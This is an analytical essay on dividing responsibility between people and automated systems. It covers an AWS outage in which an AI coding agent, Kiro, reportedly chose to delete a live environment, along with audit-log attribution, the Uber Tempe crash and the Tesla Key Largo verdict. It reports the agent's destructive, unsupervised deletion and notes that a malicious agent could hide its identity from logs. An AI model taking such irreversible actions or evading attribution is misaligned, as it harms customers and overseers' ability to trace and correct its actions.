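CloudTrail is the audit trail for AWS. According to AWS, an entry includes the caller's identity, the time, the source network address, what the caller requested and how the service responded. The entries for the December outage are not public. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that Amazon did not release its internal report on the cause either. But AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* documents the format, so we can work out what an entry for a deletion under an engineer's role would ordinarily contain.

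| Part of the entry | What it records | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Identity type | That the caller used temporary keys from a role | Whether a person or a program was using the keys |
| Role name | Which role's permissions applied | Whether anyone meant the role to allow this action |
| Session name | A label set when the session began | Whether the label names the person who acted |
| Multi-factor flag | Whether the user also logged in with a second device | Whether the user made this particular request |
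| Source identity (optional) | The original user behind the role | Whether an agent was acting for that user |

The multi-factor flag could mislead an investigator. If an engineer logged in with a code from a phone and then started an agent, the agent's requests would carry the same flag as the engineer's own. The engineer would seem to have confirmed each request by phone, even though the code was used only to verify who opened the session.

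AWS (2021) added the source identity because many people can use the same role, and administrators had to piece together several log entries to find out who did what. The field can hold the name of a user or an application, so a company could require its agents to identify themselves there. But AWS suggested that employees enter their own user names, and told administrators that they could then "rely on the user name to identify who is responsible". This treats identifying the user as enough to establish responsibility. That was a reasonable shortcut when the person named had usually typed the command, but it fails when an agent shares the session. The name also stays attached if the session switches to a second role.

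CloudTrail has fields for some kinds of intermediary. One records the AWS service that makes a request for a customer, and another records the account number of an outside supplier with delegated access. None of the documented identity fields is specifically for AI agents. If Quinn is right about CloudFormation, the entries for individual deletions may have named CloudFormation but not the agent that used it.

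An investigator might still find traces of an agent elsewhere in the log entry, which can include a description of the program that sent the request. Amazon's Q Developer adds its own marker to that description. Whether Kiro left a similar marker in December is unknown.

Steele (2026), in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, demonstrated a more explicit record for the case in which an engineer and an agent share a laptop. Coding agents usually leave identifying information, such as the number of the current conversation, in the settings of the programs they start. Steele's tool looks for this information when a program requests AWS keys and passes on what it finds. The CloudTrail entry then lists the user, "aidan", and the agent, "amp", with its conversation number. Someone investigating a missing storage folder could use that number to look up the conversation in which the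 agent deleted it.

Steele describes the detection as best-effort, since a malicious agent could start a program without leaving the identifying information. The code is AI-generated, and Steele had not reviewed it closely. In an accident like the one in December, where no one was hiding anything, such an entry would probably have been enough to tell the engineer's commands from Kiro's.

### Whether any tool could have caused the outage

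Amazon's main defence was that a misconfigured role could cause the same problem with "any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". This is correct as a statement about permissions. With the same role, an engineer typing the wrong command or a faulty script could also have deleted the environment. A narrower role would have prevented all of these accidents.

The role made the deletion possible, but it does not explain why deletion was chosen over other ways of making the change. An engineer working by hand makes that choice and can hesitate or ask a colleague first. A conventional script deletes what its author told it to delete. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so the engineer who started it may not know that deletion is among them. The newspaper's sources said that Kiro chose the deletion. Amazon's statement did not address who or what chose it.

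Although any tool could have caused the outage, some tools may be more likely to cause one than others. To measure Kiro's contribution, Amazon would have to compare how often engineers and agents with the same access delete a live environment when they face the same problem. The company said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no figures, and one outage is not enough to show whether they are. Engineers sometimes delete and rebuild an environment on purpose, so Kiro's plan was not absurd in itself. The error may have been to carry it out while customers depended on the system.

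Amazon also said that Kiro "requests authorization before taking any action" by default and that users configure which actions it may take. Kiro may have asked for permission, and the engineer may have granted it. If the request made clear what Kiro would delete, the engineer came close to choosing the deletion. Alternatively, someone may have changed the default so that Kiro could proceed without asking. The important human decision would then have come earlier, perhaps from someone other than the engineer.

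Amazon has not said which of these happened. The senior employee quoted by the Financial Times said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests the second, but that remark covered more than one incident, so it is weak evidence about this one.

### The engineer's part and the company's

"User error" could refer to letting Kiro work on the live system or to setting up the role. Amazon specified that it meant the role's setup, but did not say whether the engineer who used the role had also configured it. If an administrator had written the permissions, the administrator made the error, even though the engineer was the user.

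The phrase "broader permissions than expected" raises a similar problem, because Amazon did not say who had expected narrower permissions. If the engineer believed the system would refuse a dangerous change without a second approval, they had some reason to let the agent run. They took a much larger risk if they knew the role could delete the environment and had switched off Kiro's requests for authorisation.

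The engineer could probably have limited Kiro's actions or watched it more closely, and had some duty to do so when working on a system customers were using. Whoever designed the role could have left out permission to delete. Whoever ran the approval process could have made AWS enforce it, so that no role allowed a change to the live system without a reviewer. Kiro's developers could have made the tool stop before any deletion, whatever the user's settings.

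Amazon's managers had also encouraged employees to use Kiro, setting a goal of 80 percent weekly use and tracking adoption, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. An engineer who used Kiro was doing what the company wanted, so the decision to use an agent is a poor basis for blame. The company's encouragement would not excuse approving a deletion without reading it.

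After the outage, Amazon introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for access to live systems. In The Decoder's view, these measures fit poorly with the claim that the problem was simply user error. They do not prove that Amazon was at fault, since a careful company might add safeguards after almost any accident. But they show that Amazon, unlike the engineer, could impose a check on everyone. They also suggest that the second approval, though normal before December, had not been mandatory everywhere.

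Quinn is harsher, observing that AWS usually explains an ordinary outage in a short notice but published a combative rebuttal once someone suggested that AI was involved. Quinn concludes that the company worked harder to defend its AI's reputation than its engineers' reputation. This only partly resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, because faulty access controls are often an organisation's failure, and Amazon's statement did not name the engineer or mention any punishment. Amazon has not disclosed what happened to the engineer.

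### The retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's shopping website and app had several outages during one week in early 2026, which the Financial Times linked to AI. In its second rebuttal, published on March 11, Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

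The company again cited user error, but this time it added that its own systems had let the error have a "broader impact than it should have". This explanation is better than the one it gave in February because it separates the mistake from the conditions that let it spread. The same distinction applies to the December outage, where broad permissions and a missing approval let one decision take down a service for 13 hours.

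Amazon nevertheless maintained that the cause of the March incident was "unrelated to AI". This is hard to reconcile with its own account that the engineer acted on an AI tool's bad advice. The company may have meant that the outdated wiki would also have misled a person who read it directly. Even so, the tool presented old information as usable advice, and whether the engineer was careless depends partly on whether the answer included its source and date.

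A log entry naming the engineer would presumably have been accurate here, since Amazon says the engineer decided to follow the advice. Adding a field for the agent's identity would have changed nothing. An investigator would have needed the engineer's exchange with the tool and the wiki page the advice came from.

Amazon's own explanation also changed before staff met to review the outages. Fortune (2026) reported that an internal document had originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that, according to CNBC, someone deleted the reference before the meeting. In a passage quoted by OSNews, the document also listed as a contributing factor new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established". The deletion may have corrected an overstatement, if only one incident involved an AI tool, as Amazon says, or it may have removed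 a cause that the company preferred not to discuss. Amazon has not published the two versions or the evidence behind them.

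## The Uber test car crash and the safety driver

On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over if the software failed, but she spent most of the last six seconds looking down. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, but Vasquez later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

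Nobody doubted that software was driving the Uber car in Tempe, and the car's data showed that Vasquez took the wheel two hundredths of a second before the impact. Because it was clear who was driving and when, the dispute was entirely about blame. In the Amazon outage, by contrast, outsiders still cannot tell whether the logs separated the agent's commands from the engineer's.

The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The report combines the car's sensor data with video of the driver, phone records and evidence about how Uber ran its tests.

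### The last six seconds

Uber's software detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. The software gave objects classed as "other" no goal, so it predicted that they would stay where they were.

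Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions and treated the object as new. This happened repeatedly with Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Classification and predicted path | Car and driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Nothing detected yet | Vasquez looks down |
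| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | Car travels at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other, stationary | No change |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, stationary | No change |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, moving along the next lane | No change |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | No change |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, stationary | No change |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, moving along the next lane | No change |
| 1.5 | Other, stationary, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around it |
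| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Software detects an emergency and holds back braking |
| About 1 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Alert sounds, and software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Vasquez turns the wheel at 39 mph |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Even if it had, its designers had not included crossing a road away from a crosswalk among the goals it could assign to pedestrians. It could have predicted such a crossing only from her movement, which required keeping the same classification long enough to use her earlier positions.

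### Why the software held back the brakes

Uber was concerned that the car would brake violently for hazards that did not exist, so it limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g) and limited how quickly the braking could build up. Tempe police later found that the car could have braked at an average of 0.92 g on that stretch of road.

If avoiding a collision required more than these limits allowed, the software suppressed braking for one second. During that second it checked whether the hazard was real, and the driver could take over, but the software did not alert the driver when the second began. Afterwards, it braked up to its limit only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

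The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. According to the two companies, Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its automatic braking avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the rest. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, found on a closed course that the standard car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

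The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a planned manoeuvre could make technical sense in an experimental system. But together, these decisions left an alert human as the only dependable protection for someone crossing where Herzberg did.

### The evidence about the driver and the company

An Uber camera inside the car filmed Vasquez throughout the trip. From the video, investigators calculated that she was looking toward the bottom of the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. She looked there 23 times in about the last three minutes. On the same stretch of road 23 minutes earlier, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

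Police obtained records from streaming companies showing that Vasquez's account had played a television show from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m. The crash happened at 9:58. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet through which drivers reported events to Uber, but the tablet's data showed no such activity.

These records don't establish whether Vasquez was watching the show, because the phone was outside the camera's view and the streaming records could show only that the show was playing. LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports that, according to her lawyers, the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she read a work messaging program on a company phone on her knee. She had earlier told the NTSB that her personal phone was in her purse and the company phone was on the passenger seat. The change makes the later account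 harder to believe, and no trial tested it because she pleaded guilty. If her lawyers' account was true, Uber's messages were part of the distraction, though she was still not watching the road.

The video of the road is misleading in the safety driver's favour because Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact, which suggests that even an attentive driver would have seen her very late. NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same hour found it considerably brighter than the video. A police officer driving the same car could see a stand-in for Herzberg from 637 feet away. That distance is generous, since the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, but nothing blocked the view when the software first detected Herzberg.

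Investigators had to piece together Uber's decisions, which no camera had recorded, from interviews, company documents and Uber's answers to their questions. They found that in the autumn of 2017 Uber had replaced its two-person crews with a single driver. Previously, one person had watched the road while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber said that a new tablet had made the second task simple enough for the driver to do, and that using one person per car allowed it to run more test cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including GM's self-driving affiliate Cruise, used two people.

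Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. Supervisors could have reviewed the cabin videos but rarely did. Uber could not say how often they had checked, because it kept a record only when a check found a violation. Its files therefore identified drivers caught with a phone but not supervisors who never looked at the videos.

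Uber had been warned that drivers were breaking its rule against phones. Its few checks caught 18 of them between April 2017 and February 2018, and it dismissed nine and retrained nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos before the crash. She had no disciplinary record and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

### The findings and the prosecution

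The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber contributed by assessing safety risks poorly, overseeing drivers ineffectively, and doing too little to guard against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that usually works. It attributed all three failures to Uber's inadequate safety culture.

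The agency also listed Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The state had not required Uber to apply for permission to test its cars or to submit a safety plan.

The criminal case was much narrower. Maricopa County, where Tempe lies, passed it to Yavapai County because Maricopa had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign (Jones Day, 2019). On March 4, 2019, Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Polk wrote, without giving reasons, that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (Polk, 2019). She returned the case to Maricopa County to consider other charges and recommended an expert analysis of what the driver could have seen, because the collision video was probably inaccurate.

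Polk made this decision more than eight months before the NTSB published its final report. Some of Uber's choices were already public. A preliminary NTSB report from May 2018, described in Popular Science's *The role of humans in self-driving cars is even more complicated*, disclosed that emergency braking was off under computer control and that Uber relied on the driver to intervene. Polk cited a thorough review of "all the evidence presented" but did not say in the letter how much of it concerned Uber's supervision of its drivers.

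Maricopa County prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, a felony. On July 28, 2023 (Newsday, 2023), she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation, arguing that Uber shared the blame. The conviction was for an undesignated felony, which a court could reduce to a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

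Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme, according to Fortune (2019), and the governor suspended its permission to test there. Vasquez lost her job when the Tempe operation closed, and waited more than five years for the criminal case to end. After the sentencing, the county attorney, Rachel Mitchell, said Vasquez had been "responsible for the operation of a vehicle on our city streets", according to a statement quoted by Gizmodo. Vasquez had been assigned that responsibility, but Uber's software was operating the vehicle at the time.

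### The driver's "one job"

At the sentencing, the prosecutor Tiffany Brady told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. This is a strong argument because Uber had told its drivers not to use phones, and Vasquez could have put hers away at any time. The drivers' training also included dummies that imitated jaywalking pedestrians, and Vasquez told investigators that she routinely encountered real jaywalkers.

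The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to react, which would probably have been enough to prevent the crash or reduce its severity. But even an attentive driver might have spent part of that time deciding whether to intervene or waiting for the car to brake by itself. The tablet displayed the route and the car's movement, and no alarm sounded when the software misclassified an object. Uber also expected drivers to take over only when a collision was imminent.

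Brady's description also leaves out the second job Uber had given its drivers, which required them to look away from the road now and then to use the tablet. Tablet use cannot explain the crash, because Vasquez had not touched the tablet for about 19 minutes before it.

Vasquez's lawyer argued more broadly that a crash was only a matter of time once Uber put her in the car alone. Research on automation complacency partly supports this. Studies have found complacency in simulated industrial control rooms, air traffic control and aviation accidents. People are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so a supervisor can become less reliable as the machine improves. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and Vasquez had completed it 73 times in autonomous mode. Each uneventful trip gave her less reason to expect an emergency.

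This matters for control because safety drivers can brake in time only if they notice the need to. They can try to stay alert, but that is hard during hours of monitoring in which almost nothing happens. The company can do more to prevent lapses, because it decides how many people are in the car, how long they work and whether anything warns them when their attention drifts. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. A new camera system sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds.

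Complacency explains drifting attention better than it explains a decision to stream a television show. Vasquez started streaming about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so her distraction did not develop gradually during a dull drive. Her earlier trips may have taught her that she could get away with it. The NTSB called her longest glance deliberate engagement in distraction, but also described her prolonged distraction as a typical effect of complacency.

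In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green argues that the investigation's conclusion is inconsistent because the agency correctly described an inevitable loss of vigilance and then named the driver as the probable cause. Green also objects to the word "complacency" because it places the fault inside the person's head. The word does sound like a character flaw, which makes it a poor name for an effect that researchers find in many kinds of work. But a driver still chooses whether to start a show before a shift at the wheel, even if some loss of vigilance is inevitable.

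Vasquez therefore deserves a substantial share of the blame, though this does not reduce Uber's share. Uber trained its drivers to expect jaywalkers because its software did not account for them. It had caught 18 drivers using phones, yet it put only one driver in each car and rarely checked the cameras. Uber could foresee that some driver would be looking away when the software failed, even if it could not know which one.

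Uber also had the means to improve the car. In Uber's own simulation, software from September 2018 recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Its engineers also found a way to keep Volvo's emergency braking on during tests. Uber made these changes with hindsight and tested them at no more than 25 mph, so they do not prove the same design would have avoided false alarms at 45 mph. Adding a second person or reviewing the videos required no new technology.

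Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone fits the outcome of the criminal case better than it fits Vasquez's conduct. Only the nearest human was punished, but she had a real chance to prevent the death.

### Why the NTSB looks for causes and not guilt

The NTSB investigates accidents to find what led to them and what changes might prevent more. It can cite both a state's weak rules and a driver's phone use without deciding how much punishment either deserves. Its finding of "probable cause" concerns safety, not criminal guilt. A criminal court has to decide whether a particular defendant committed a particular offence, and prosecutors must prove it beyond reasonable doubt.

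Federal rules describe NTSB investigations as fact-finding proceedings with "no formal issues and no adverse parties". Uber, Volvo and Arizona's transportation department were formal parties to the Tempe investigation. The NTSB interviewed Vasquez but does not list her as a party. She did not have a defendant's opportunity to contest the evidence, which is another reason not to treat the NTSB's finding about her as a judgment.

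The U.S. Code bars any part of an NTSB accident report from evidence in a civil action for damages over the accident. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a case about a helicopter company in which a federal court in Washington State excluded both an NTSB report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Use of reports* allows investigators who testify to cite the factual report they prepared, but bars them from using the agency's final report for any purpose. If Herzberg's family had sued instead of settling, they could not have presented the agency's findings about Vasquez or about Uber's inadequate safety culture. They would have had to prove Uber's failings with company documents and witnesses. The restriction may encourage companies to cooperate with investigators, since the agency's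 conclusions cannot be used against them in a damages suit.

The statute's ban mentions only civil actions, so it does not by itself keep a report out of a criminal trial. A separate rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Testimony in Federal, State, or local criminal investigations and other proceedings* (2006), allows NTSB staff to testify in criminal investigations. The agency prefers them to wait until the factual report is ready, but recognises that a grand jury may need their testimony sooner.

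These limits don't apply to news coverage. LAist reported Vasquez's guilty plea together with the NTSB's finding that her failure to watch the road was the main cause of the crash. It also listed Uber's failures as contributing factors but did not mention that the NTSB does not assign blame.

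## The Tesla crash at Key Largo and the split of fault

On the night of April 25, 2019, a Tesla Model S ran a stop sign in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck a couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The Tesla's driver, George McGee, was using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, and had reached down for a phone he had dropped. A federal jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla, whereas only the safety driver faced punishment after the Tempe crash.

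### How McGee and Autopilot shared control

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts both sides agreed on before the trial. Autopilot combined cruise control, which held a set speed and kept a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, with Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. The owner's manual said Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, with a fully attentive driver. The car still let McGee use Autopilot on Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road that is mostly unlit.

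On that road the cruise control would go no faster than 45 mph. McGee pressed the accelerator and took the car to 62 mph. The dashboard displayed a warning that the cruise control would not brake while he pressed the pedal, but the car continued to steer itself. The two sides disagreed over whether pressing the pedal also disabled automatic emergency braking, a separate feature.

As the car approached a T-junction, McGee dropped his phone and reached for it. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no alert and did not brake. About 1.65 seconds before impact, Autopilot shut itself off and displayed an alert.

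### What McGee admitted and what he expected

McGee told the 911 operator, "Oh my God, I wasn't looking." He told the police that he had been using cruise control, and that he had looked down and run the stop sign. He later acknowledged that an attentive driver would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or 11 seconds at 62 mph. He also said he had known before the crash that reacting to a stop sign was his job and not the car's.

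But McGee had expected Autopilot to help him avoid collisions. He testified that if there was a parked car, "it would stop and not hit it". This is compatible with his admissions, since a driver can know that a car ignores stop signs and still expect it to avoid a parked vehicle. He said his beliefs came from information in the car and probably from online videos, one of which showed people driving Teslas hands-free. His testimony should be read with some caution because the victims had sued him too, which gave him a reason to blame the car.

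The car's records also showed that he had often ignored its warnings. In three months of owning the car, he had 23 "strikeouts", in which it locked him out of Autopilot for inattentive driving. He frequently pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and continued with Autopilot on. On the night of the crash, he already had one strikeout and was one warning away from another.

These records are evidence against both McGee and Tesla. McGee had plenty of notice that he was not paying enough attention. Tesla had recorded his misuse but had not significantly restricted his use of Autopilot.

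### The verdict in figures

Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla, arguing that Autopilot was defectively designed and that the company had not given adequate warnings. McGee had settled with them, so he was not a defendant, but the jury still had to decide his share of the fault. It gave its verdict on August 1, 2025. Singleton Schreiber, the plaintiffs' law firm, lists the sums awarded, which can be added to get the total.

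| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation for Benavides Leon's parents | $59 million |
| Compensation for Angulo | $70 million |
| Total compensation | $129 million |
| Tesla's 33 percent of the compensation | $42.57 million |
| Punitive damages, against Tesla alone | $200 million |
| Total owed by Tesla | $242.57 million |

News reports usually round Tesla's total to $243 million. The remaining $86.43 million of compensation is McGee's share, which Tesla does not have to pay. The jury assigned Tesla only a third of the fault, but Tesla owes about 74 percent of all the money awarded because punitive damages are meant to punish a defendant and are not divided by share of fault.

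An injured driver who sued Tesla and received the same split of fault as McGee would collect nothing in most states, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Many states bar claims by people who bear most of the fault for their own injuries.

Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million before the trial. After the verdict, Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to overturn it, order a new trial or reduce the award. She refused in a decision made public on February 20, 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" the verdict, according to Claims Journal (2026).

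Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed a brief supporting Tesla, *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), asking the court to reverse both the finding of liability and the punitive award. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending that August, and no ruling has been reported since.

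The punitive award may be the most vulnerable part of the verdict. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the two sides had agreed before the trial to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, but disagreed about which figure to multiply. Tesla would multiply its own share of roughly $43 million, which would reduce its total bill to about $172 million. The plaintiffs would multiply the full $129 million in compensation, which would set the limit at $387 million, well above the jury's award.

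Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that there is no basis for punishing Tesla when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. But a company can act very badly and still cause only a third of the harm. Tesla has a better argument in *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in another Autopilot case. Tesla describes the evidence in the two cases as materially identical.

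### The file Tesla said it did not have

After a serious crash, a Tesla sends the company a file of data from its cameras and other sensors, called a snapshot. Tesla can use it to make a video showing what the car's software detected and planned to do. Electrek (2025), whose account is hostile to Tesla, says McGee's car uploaded its snapshot within about three minutes and then deleted its own copy. The car actually marked the copy for deletion, which is standard for Teslas and left the data recoverable.

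The police tried to obtain the data about two months later. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service center. A technician copied some data to a thumb drive and told him the data was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, where the snapshot was stored. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it.

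The plaintiffs began asking Tesla for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla supplied video from the forward-facing camera and some diagnostic logs, but said it had never received the complete snapshot. The *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) describes how Tesla searched for it. Tesla normally indexes a snapshot under two numbers, one for the car's Autopilot computer and one for the trip. It found neither number in its indexes and concluded that the car had not sent the file.

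In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the computers from the Highway Patrol. Their forensic expert was Alan Moore, an accident reconstruction engineer. They also hired a hacker known online as greentheonly, who had recovered data from many damaged Teslas. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it contained. The hacker objected because starting it could trigger a software update and overwrite the file. He worked from a forensic copy of the computer's contents instead. That October he found the snapshot within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it moments after the crash.

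Tesla then admitted that the data had been on its servers all along. The plaintiffs accused it of deliberately hiding and trying to destroy evidence, and asked Bloom to decide the case in their favor without a trial. In April 2025 she declined, because she was not persuaded that Tesla had acted willfully. She found Tesla negligent and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs for recovering and testing the data.

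At the trial that summer, according to Thadani and Siddiqui, an engineer on Tesla's Autopilot team testified that someone at the company had probably taken action to delete the central copy. The testimony may be consistent with Tesla's admission, since Tesla's system unpacks each snapshot and spreads the contents across several servers. It makes a simple indexing error a less complete explanation, but it does not show why anyone would have deleted the copy.

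### What the recovered data added

The plaintiffs used the snapshot to make their own video, which they played for the jury. It showed the software detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, and planning a path straight through the parked Tahoe. The jury could see that the car had detected the danger but had not warned McGee.

But the video also helped Tesla. At 62 mph a car travels about 91 feet per second, so the first detection came less than two seconds before the impact. An alert at that point would have left McGee very little time to react. The plaintiffs said separate radar data showed the car detecting the Tahoe from over 350 feet, or nearly four seconds away, but an attentive driver would have had much longer than that. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, called the snapshot "amazingly helpful" to the company for this reason.

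In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) said the car did nothing because the detections came from a "shadow mode" that collected data for developing future features and could not brake or steer. It argued that a car that braked for objects outside its lane would also brake for hazards that did not exist. Uber had restricted its test car's braking because of a similar concern.

It is hard to know how much the snapshot affected the verdict. Jurors saw its contents but also heard at length about Tesla's failure to produce it. Bloom ruled that the company's handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages, though she let the plaintiffs argue that it showed Tesla knew its product was defective. Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, told the press afterwards that she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. If she is right, the jury awarded part of the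 $200 million to punish Tesla for what it did after the crash.

Until they recovered the computers, the plaintiffs had been preparing for trial without the snapshot. In that case, the jury would have had the camera video, the logs and McGee's repeated admissions, but much less evidence of what the software had detected. The jury might still have blamed Tesla for Autopilot's design. But a manufacturer that holds the only detailed record of an event can leave the user with more of the blame by failing to find that record.

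McGee could not have supplied that record himself when he spoke to the police. Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) quotes a lawyer, Mike Nelson, who advises Tesla owners to have their insurer keep a wrecked car until they know what happened. Keeping the car may no longer be enough, because greentheonly says Tesla has tightened its controls and he could no longer extract such data. An employee blamed for an AI agent's actions could face the same difficulty if only the supplier had a record of what the agent had read and done.

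A more complete record can also increase the user's share of the blame. In 2026 a Tesla crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver said the car was on Autopilot (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). The NTSB later found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden the system, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

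### The accelerator and the admission

Tesla mainly argues that McGee alone caused the crash at Key Largo. He was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for the last 20 seconds. Tesla says no car sold in 2019 would have stopped while its driver was "telling it to 'go.'"

Tesla has a strong answer to the claim that the car should have braked. Moore had never firmly concluded that emergency braking should have activated. Tesla also says that it tested top-rated 2019 cars and found none that could have avoided the collision, and that the plaintiffs did not name one that could.

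However, it is a weaker answer to the plaintiffs' other two design complaints, that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads and did too little to keep them attentive. Tesla made both choices before McGee touched the pedal. Its system also let him exceed the 45 mph limit while the car kept steering. After the dashboard warned him that the cruise control would not brake, he got no further alert for over a minute, until Autopilot shut itself off just before the impact.

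The plaintiffs had difficulty showing that a different design would have prevented the crash. Their experts conceded that McGee's phone might have distracted him even without Autopilot, and other drivers have run the same stop sign in cars without it. Cummings thought the stricter monitoring Tesla introduced in a later recall would "probably" have suspended McGee from using Autopilot that day. His 23 strikeouts make this plausible, though he could still have driven the car himself and dropped his phone.

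Tesla also says that its choices were normal at the time. More than 70 models had driver-assistance systems in 2019, and only one, a Cadillac, restricted its system to approved roads. But after investigating a fatal 2016 Tesla crash, the NTSB had already recommended that manufacturers limit these systems to the conditions they were designed for and monitor drivers more effectively. Tesla did not respond, and it maintains that the federal vehicle safety regulator rejected the recommendations. Common practice is evidence that a design was reasonable, but Tesla had received specific warnings about this one.

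After the verdict, Tesla's lawyers accused the plaintiffs of blaming the car when the driver had accepted responsibility "from day one", according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million*. McGee's admissions, especially those he made within minutes of the crash, are good evidence about his own conduct but poor evidence about Tesla's, because he could not have known that night what the software had detected and had no special knowledge of how other manufacturers kept drivers attentive. Someone who honestly admits fault may be right even if others were also at fault.

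McGee had the best chance to prevent the death and knew that watching the road was his job, so it seems right that he received most of the blame. Tesla's exact share of one third is harder to justify, but the company's record of his strikeouts is a good reason to give it a substantial share.

### Why a log entry cannot divide fault

Mock jurors divide fault in invented cases, but the Florida jury's percentages determined how much compensation Tesla owed. The jury reached them after three weeks of evidence, much of it about decisions made long before the drive. A log with a single identity field cannot record such a division. For the Key Largo crash, it could name McGee, who set the speed, or Autopilot, which was steering until just before the impact. Either entry would leave out the other's role and the people who designed the system.

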